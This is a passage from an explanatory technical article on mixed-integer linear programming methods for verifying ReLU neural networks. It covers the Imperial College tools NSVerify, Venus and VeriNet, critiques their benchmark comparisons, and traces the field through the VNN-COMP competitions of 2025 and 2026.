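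Planet also worked on an MNIST network with 1,341 nodes, though its running times were erratic. It took 4 minutes 25 seconds to find an image whose score for the digit 2 was at least 20 higher than its score for any other digit, and nearly 33 minutes for a margin of 30. It proved in under 5 minutes that a margin of 50 is impossible, but ran for four hours without an answer for a margin of 35.

### The TwinStream comparison

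In 2018, in the first direct test of the Imperial code against other tools, Akintunde and colleagues used NSVerify, which was derived from the 2017 method. NSVerify can also check a controller acting on its environment over several steps, but in this test they used it only on networks by themselves.

The comparison used TwinStream, a benchmark that Bunel and colleagues had created. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network, subtracts one copy's output from the other's, and adds a positive constant. The two outputs cancel, so the result always equals that constant. The task is to prove that the result is always positive, which is true in all 81 cases. This is obvious to a person who knows how the network was built, but a solver is given only the weights.

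Bunel's group wrote two further competitors to NSVerify, Reluplex and Planet. MIP re-implements the big-M method, using Planet's approximation to set M for each neuron. BaB (branch and bound) splits the range of inputs instead of the neurons' states. It halves the range along its longest side, uses Planet's approximation to find a lower limit on the output in each half, and keeps splitting wherever that limit isn't good enough.

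Each tool had two hours per property. A "win" means that it was the fastest on that property.

| Tool | Success rate | Properties solved | Average time | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSVerify | 62.96% | 51 | 2106.8 s | 16 |
| Reluplex | 53.08% | 43 | 2135.5 s | 4 |
| MIP | 69.14% | 56 | 2430.2 s | 7 |
| BaB | 29.63% | 24 | 5212.5 s | 5 |
| Planet | 64.20% | 52 | 2807.9 s | 29 |

NSVerify had the lowest average time, MIP solved the most properties, and Planet had the most wins. Akintunde and colleagues therefore seem right to conclude only that NSVerify is competitive.

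NSVerify's lead on average time is doubtful, however, because runs that fail early lower a tool's average. NSVerify failed on 30 properties. If all 30 had timed out and each counted as 7,200 seconds (the rule in Bunel and colleagues' study), the failures alone would have brought its average to 2,667 seconds, above its reported average. Under that rule, at least seven must have ended early, for instance by running out of memory. If every failure counted as the full two hours, MIP would have a lower average than NSVerify.

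The win counts aren't very stable either. When Bunel and colleagues ran the other four tools on the same benchmark, MIP had 41 wins and Planet had 13. Adding NSVerify could have reduced MIP's wins, but it can't explain why Planet's rose from 13 to 29. Differences in hardware, software versions or settings probably contributed. The success rates barely changed between the two studies.

TwinStream is also an unusual test because its networks have random, untrained weights, each neuron has an exact twin, and there are no violations to find. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the twins favour methods that reason explicitly about neurons' states, as MIP and Planet do.

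### Results on other networks

Bunel and colleagues also ran their four tools on two sets of queries about trained networks. On 188 aircraft queries, again with a two-hour limit, BaB solved 83.5%, Reluplex 79.8%, MIP 49.5% and Planet 46.3%. Splitting the inputs works well here because the networks have only five. On TwinStream, BaB slowed down a lot as the number of inputs grew, while MIP and Planet were more sensitive to the number of layers.

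MILP had some success on the aircraft networks, but Reluplex was clearly better. MILP was especially slow when there was a violation to find, averaging 6,014 seconds against a limit of 7,200. All eight queries on which Katz and colleagues had tested Gurobi had a violation to find.

The 500 vehicle-collision queries were much easier. MIP, Planet and BaB solved them all, and MIP and Planet took less than a second on average. Reluplex missed violations that the other tools found in three of the queries, and on TwinStream it reported 17 violations that don't exist. Bunel and colleagues reported these errors to Reluplex's developers, Katz and colleagues, who traced the three collision errors to numerical instability. They had warned in their paper that their floating-point safeguards did not guarantee soundness.

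In the later revision, Bunel and colleagues compared several versions of the MILP method. The method was much slower on the aircraft networks with ranges from interval arithmetic than with ranges from Planet's approximation. They also found that it helps to have the solver minimise the network's output, whereas Lomuscio and Maganti have it look for any solution. On the collision queries, the versions that only looked for a solution sometimes returned false counterexamples because of the large constants in the encoding.

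Katz's group later replaced Reluplex with Marabou, released in 2019, which supports other piecewise-linear functions as well as the ReLU.

### Who had the encoding first?

Several groups developed MILP encodings at about the same time. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess published theirs in 2017 and paid more attention to M, proposing several ways to choose it to keep the relaxation tight. Dutta and colleagues combined a MILP with local search. The search finds an input with a high output, and the solver then checks whether any input gives a higher one. Tjeng and colleagues, who built MIPVerify, used separate lower and upper limits for each neuron, which gives the triangle when relaxed.

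The Reluplex paper, public by February 2017, gave a big-M encoding of a ReLU before Lomuscio and Maganti did, and they cite it for "informal linear encodings" of individual neurons. They present their contribution as a formal encoding of whole layers, with a theorem connecting it to reachability. They say that using one 0/1 variable per neuron is important for efficiency and that they demonstrate this later in the paper, but none of their experiments compares one variable with two. The difference probably matters little, because the two variables in the Reluplex encoding must add up to 1, so a solver can easily eliminate one of them.

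Akintunde and colleagues say that the groups behind the tools they compared seem to have worked in parallel, without contact with each other. Bunel and colleagues credit the big-M approach jointly to Lomuscio and Maganti and to Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess. This credit seems fair for the use of big-M as a verification method in its own right, since Katz and colleagues had used it only as a baseline for Reluplex.

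## How did later Imperial tools build on the encoding?

Later Imperial tools extended the encoding to many steps, and then made it faster. A reachability query covers only one decision by a controller, but each push on the cart changes the state the controller faces at its next decision. A controller may therefore pass every single-step query and still drop the pole later.

### Network systems and NSVerify

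In the thesis, Maganti combines a controller and its environment into a "network system". One function turns the state into the network's input, and another turns the network's output into an action. An environment function then computes the next state from the current state and the action. For the pendulum, the first function supplies the sine and cosine of the angle, the second clips the torque to between −2 and 2, and the environment function applies the equations of motion for one short time step.

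Each part becomes a set of linear constraints, and equalities link its output to the input of the next part. Clipping consists of straight segments, so a MILP can represent it exactly. A sine curve doesn't, so Maganti trained a small ReLU network to approximate it and encoded that network the same way as the controller.

Maganti wanted to check formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for expressing properties over time, such as "the pole never falls". Checking them requires describing all the states the system can be in after each step. Maganti approximated these sets of states with linear constraints, but fully defined the method only for two-dimensional states and implemented only parts of it. ReVerify, the Python library that came out of the thesis, contains code for turning networks into constraints and for handling sets of two-dimensional states.

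Akintunde and colleagues released NSVerify in 2018. The user chooses a number of steps n, and the tool encodes n copies of the controller and the environment in a single MILP. The state that one copy outputs is the input to the next. A solution gives the system's state and action at each step.

They tested this on a pendulum that starts up to π/64 (about 3°) right of vertical and may be moving further right. The query was whether its angle could still be at least some small value after n steps. They tried four such values, from π/70 down to π/500. Each step adds about 1,214 constraints, and the solving times for the four values were:

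| Steps | 0/1 variables | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 0.06 s |
| 2 | 492 | 0.16 to 0.26 s |
| 4 | 984 | 1.5 to 2.2 s |
| 6 | 1,476 | 17 to 20 s |
| 8 | 1,968 | 77 to 150 s |

The program grows eightfold between the first row and the last, and the solving time more than a thousandfold. Eight steps cover only 0.4 seconds of the pendulum's motion.

For an unlimited number of steps, Akintunde and colleagues propose increasing n until no new states appear. That may never happen, so this procedure is sound but incomplete.

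A single-step query found what they call a possible bug. With the pendulum leaning left and moving left, the controller applied a slight torque to the left, when it should have pushed right. The mirror-image query on the other side found no such state, and they conclude that the controller doesn't behave symmetrically. (The paper gives the starting angles as −π/8 to −π/16, but the reported state has an angle of −0.049, which is outside that range. One of the two is presumably a misprint.)

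### The approximated environment

NSVerify's answers are exact for the environment it is given. For the pendulum, that environment includes networks that approximate sine and cosine. Akintunde and colleagues point out that these networks can be made arbitrarily accurate, and that their error matters more as the number of steps grows. But one of the error measures they suggest is the average difference over a representative sample, which doesn't bound the error at any particular state. An "unreachable" verdict therefore doesn't strictly apply to the real pendulum.

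One of their published histories shows roughly how large the error is. It starts at an angle of 0.049 and an angular velocity of 0.115, and NSVerify gives velocities of −0.075 after one step and −0.176 after two. The exact equations, with the same two torques, give about −0.079 and −0.185, so the error roughly doubles from the first step to the second. The verdict is still correct here because the exact final angle is above the threshold of π/100, but it could be wrong in a case where the angle is closer to the threshold.

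### Memory and chance

The controllers in NSVerify have no memory. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019), Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues extended the approach to recurrent networks, which carry some numbers over from one step to the next. Their tool, RNSVerify, unrolls a recurrent network over a fixed number of steps into a larger feed-forward network with one copy of the original per step. Both networks compute the same function over those steps, so the ReLU encoding applies unchanged.

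In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020), Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues allowed the same action in the same state to have several possible outcomes. They kept the MILP encoding of the controller and built either one large program covering the alternatives or many smaller ones to solve in parallel. They also proved that reachability over an unlimited number of steps is undecidable in this setting, so no algorithm can settle every case. In 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio combined recurrent controllers with non-deterministic environments.

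If one knew a firm limit on the error in the approximated sine, a non-deterministic environment could also account for that error by treating every next state within the limit as possible.

### Venus: a range for each neuron

All these tools need computing time to solve the MILP. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, aimed to reduce this time for standalone networks. Their tool, Venus, still passes a big-M encoding to Gurobi, but first computes a range for every neuron's pre-activation.

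If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is stable, meaning it has the same state for every allowed input. Venus then replaces its four constraints with a single equality that sets the output to either the pre-activation or 0, so only unstable neurons need a 0/1 variable.

For the unstable neurons, the two ends of the range replace the single M, which gives the same relaxation as Planet's triangles. In the two-neuron example, this lowers the largest y the relaxation allows from 4 to 3, so the solver can rule out y ≥ 3.5 without branching.

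### Dependencies between neurons

The new idea in Venus is to look for pairs of neurons in which the state of one settles the state of the other. The spike network has such pairs, since its three neurons switch on at x = 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. If the first is inactive, so is the second. In the 2017 notation, where δ = 1 means inactive, this is the constraint δ1 ≤ δ2. (Venus uses 1 for active, so its own constraints look different.)

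Two neurons have four combinations of states, and a dependency between them rules out one. It therefore removes a quarter of the whole network's combinations, however many other neurons there are. The spike network has eight combinations. "First inactive, so second inactive" removes two, and "second inactive, so third inactive" removes another two, leaving the four that occur. Dependencies can also overlap. "First inactive, so third inactive" is true, but the other two dependencies already rule out the combinations it would remove.

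Venus finds dependencies within a layer by computing the range of one neuron's pre-activation over the inputs where another's is 0. In the spike network, the first pre-activation is 0.001 where the second is 0, and the second is −0.001 where the first is 0. These signs show that the second neuron can't be active while the first is inactive.

To find dependencies between neighbouring layers, Venus treats a neuron in the earlier layer as inactive, so that it outputs zero, and checks whether a neuron in the next layer then becomes stable. Botoeva and colleagues prove that dependencies between more distant layers would not rule out any more combinations of active and inactive neurons.

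Few dependencies exist at the start, when most neurons can still vary a lot. Each branching decision narrows the neurons' ranges and creates more dependencies, so Venus repeats the analysis during the search and adds constraints that apply only in the current branch. Repeating the analysis also takes time, and on MNIST the best compromise was to run it about once in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities Gurobi provided.

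Venus has two other ways to speed up the search. It can split the range of inputs into smaller boxes, choosing the split that makes the most neurons stable. It also adds "ideal cuts", constraints from Anderson and colleagues that make the relaxation tighter than the triangle by using a neuron's individual inputs as well as their weighted sum.

### How much faster was it?

Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with NSVerify, Marabou and Neurify, a tool based on symbolic intervals. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had three hidden layers with 2,048 neurons in total. The queries on both networks tested whether small changes to an image could alter its classification. The aircraft queries came from the Reluplex paper. Each entry gives the number of queries solved and the total time, including time spent on unsolved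 queries.

| Tool | MNIST (100 queries) | CIFAR-10 (100 queries) | Aircraft (172 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 100 in 5,953 s | 100 in 857 s | 170 in 19,643 s |
| NSVerify | 95 in 26,907 s | 100 in 6,899 s | 6 in 86,400 s |
| Neurify | 65 in 126,007 s | 76 in 87,178 s | 167 in 23,629 s |
| Marabou | 0 in 86,400 s | 0 in 86,400 s | 156 in 140,917 s |

Venus was 4.5 times as fast as NSVerify on MNIST and 8 times as fast on CIFAR-10. These are solid gains, but smaller than the "at least one order of magnitude" over competing methods claimed in the paper's introduction.

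Botoeva and colleagues report that Venus was 21 times faster than Neurify on MNIST, but they counted a full hour for each of the 35 queries on which Neurify ran out of memory. Those 35 hours make up all but about 7 seconds of Neurify's total. Venus was much more reliable, but on the MNIST queries that Venus, NSVerify and Neurify all solved, Neurify took 7 seconds and Venus took 573.

NSVerify probably also did better than its 6 out of 172 suggests. Each query was limited to one hour and each benchmark to 24 hours, and NSVerify used up the 24 hours, so it may have attempted only about 30 of the queries. Venus was clearly better on these networks. Botoeva and colleagues credit its splitting of the input range, which had also worked well for BaB there. Dependency analysis played no part, because they had switched it off.

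They also ran Venus on the MNIST queries with different parts switched on. On the images that every version solved, dependency constraints cut the plain big-M version's time by about a third, from 3,701 to 2,503 seconds, while ideal cuts reduced it by only 7%. But the version with ideal cuts solved two hard images on which the version with only dependency constraints failed. The full tool solved every image and took less than half the plain version's total time.

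In 2021 Kouvaros and Lomuscio published a successor in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*. It uses dependencies between neurons to choose which one to branch on, preferring neurons whose states determine those of many others, so that each resulting MILP has fewer 0/1 variables. They reported a performance gain of 145% over the best complete methods of the time on the fully connected ReLU networks from the first VNN-COMP, a competition for verification tools that began in 2020.

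### VeriNet and symbolic intervals

The Imperial group had entered two tools in that first competition, Venus and VeriNet. According to SAIL (2020), Venus is based on MILP and VeriNet on symbolic interval propagation, and both were among the best performers on several benchmarks. The organisers didn't rank the tools that year.

Symbolic interval propagation keeps two linear formulas in the network's inputs for each neuron, one never above the neuron's value and one never below it, instead of a lowest and a highest number. In the two-neuron example, ordinary intervals put h1 at no more than 3 and h2 at no more than 2, so y could be as high as 5. The symbolic upper limits are the sloping sides of Planet's triangles, and their sum is at most 3, so y is at most 3.

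This is the same answer the MILP relaxation with separate ranges gives, but finding it takes only a little algebra and no solver. In larger networks the symbolic limits are usually looser than those from a linear program, because each neuron has only one upper and one lower formula. But they take so much less computation that a tool can split the problem many more times.

Henriksen and Lomuscio described VeriNet in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020). When the limits are too loose to settle a query, VeriNet splits the neuron that most influences the output and tries again. It still solves linear programs to find candidate counterexamples, which it then improves by gradient descent, but it needs no 0/1 variables. The method is complete for ReLU networks and also sound for networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid,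 which the 2017 encoding can't represent exactly.

### Exact verification in 2025 and 2026

Kouvaros and colleagues (2025) list Lomuscio and Maganti's paper among the early approaches that used standard solvers. The leading tools now work more like VeriNet. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues conclude in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the best tools are converging on combining branch and bound with linear bound propagation, a family of methods that includes symbolic intervals. Graphics processors can compute such bounds for many branches at once.

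α,β-CROWN, a tool of this kind developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP in 2025. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that it had won every year since 2021. It won again in 2026, against twelve other tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

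The aircraft networks, on which Reluplex needed about 110 hours for a single property, are now a routine test. At a 2025 competition that allowed at most six hours per benchmark, three tools solved all 186 queries. The competition also included 100 3-SAT problems turned into ReLU networks, much like those in the NP-completeness proof, and three tools solved all of them. These problems had at most 100 variables, so the results don't show that the general problem is easy.

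A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about it, some of which allowed changes to only a single pixel. The same tool settled only 62.5% of the queries on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, though the designers of that benchmark had removed the easy queries. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it settled 64.5% of the queries for one dataset.

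Rounding is still a problem for the competition. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the tools both with no tolerance and with a tolerance of 10^−6. On a benchmark designed to catch unsound tools, 12 proofs by the runner-up, NeuralSAT, counted as correct with no tolerance but wrong with the tolerance. Since 2026, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance can still earn points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof.

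MILP is now a supporting method. α,β-CROWN still uses it for smaller networks, after computing tight ranges for the neurons by bound propagation, the same order as in Venus. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, includes a MILP solver among its methods. Botoeva, now at the University of Kent, entered a new tool called Bright with Max Peeperkorn and came seventh. Bright relies mainly on bound propagation on a GPU, but researchers can set it to send selected branches to a MILP solver.
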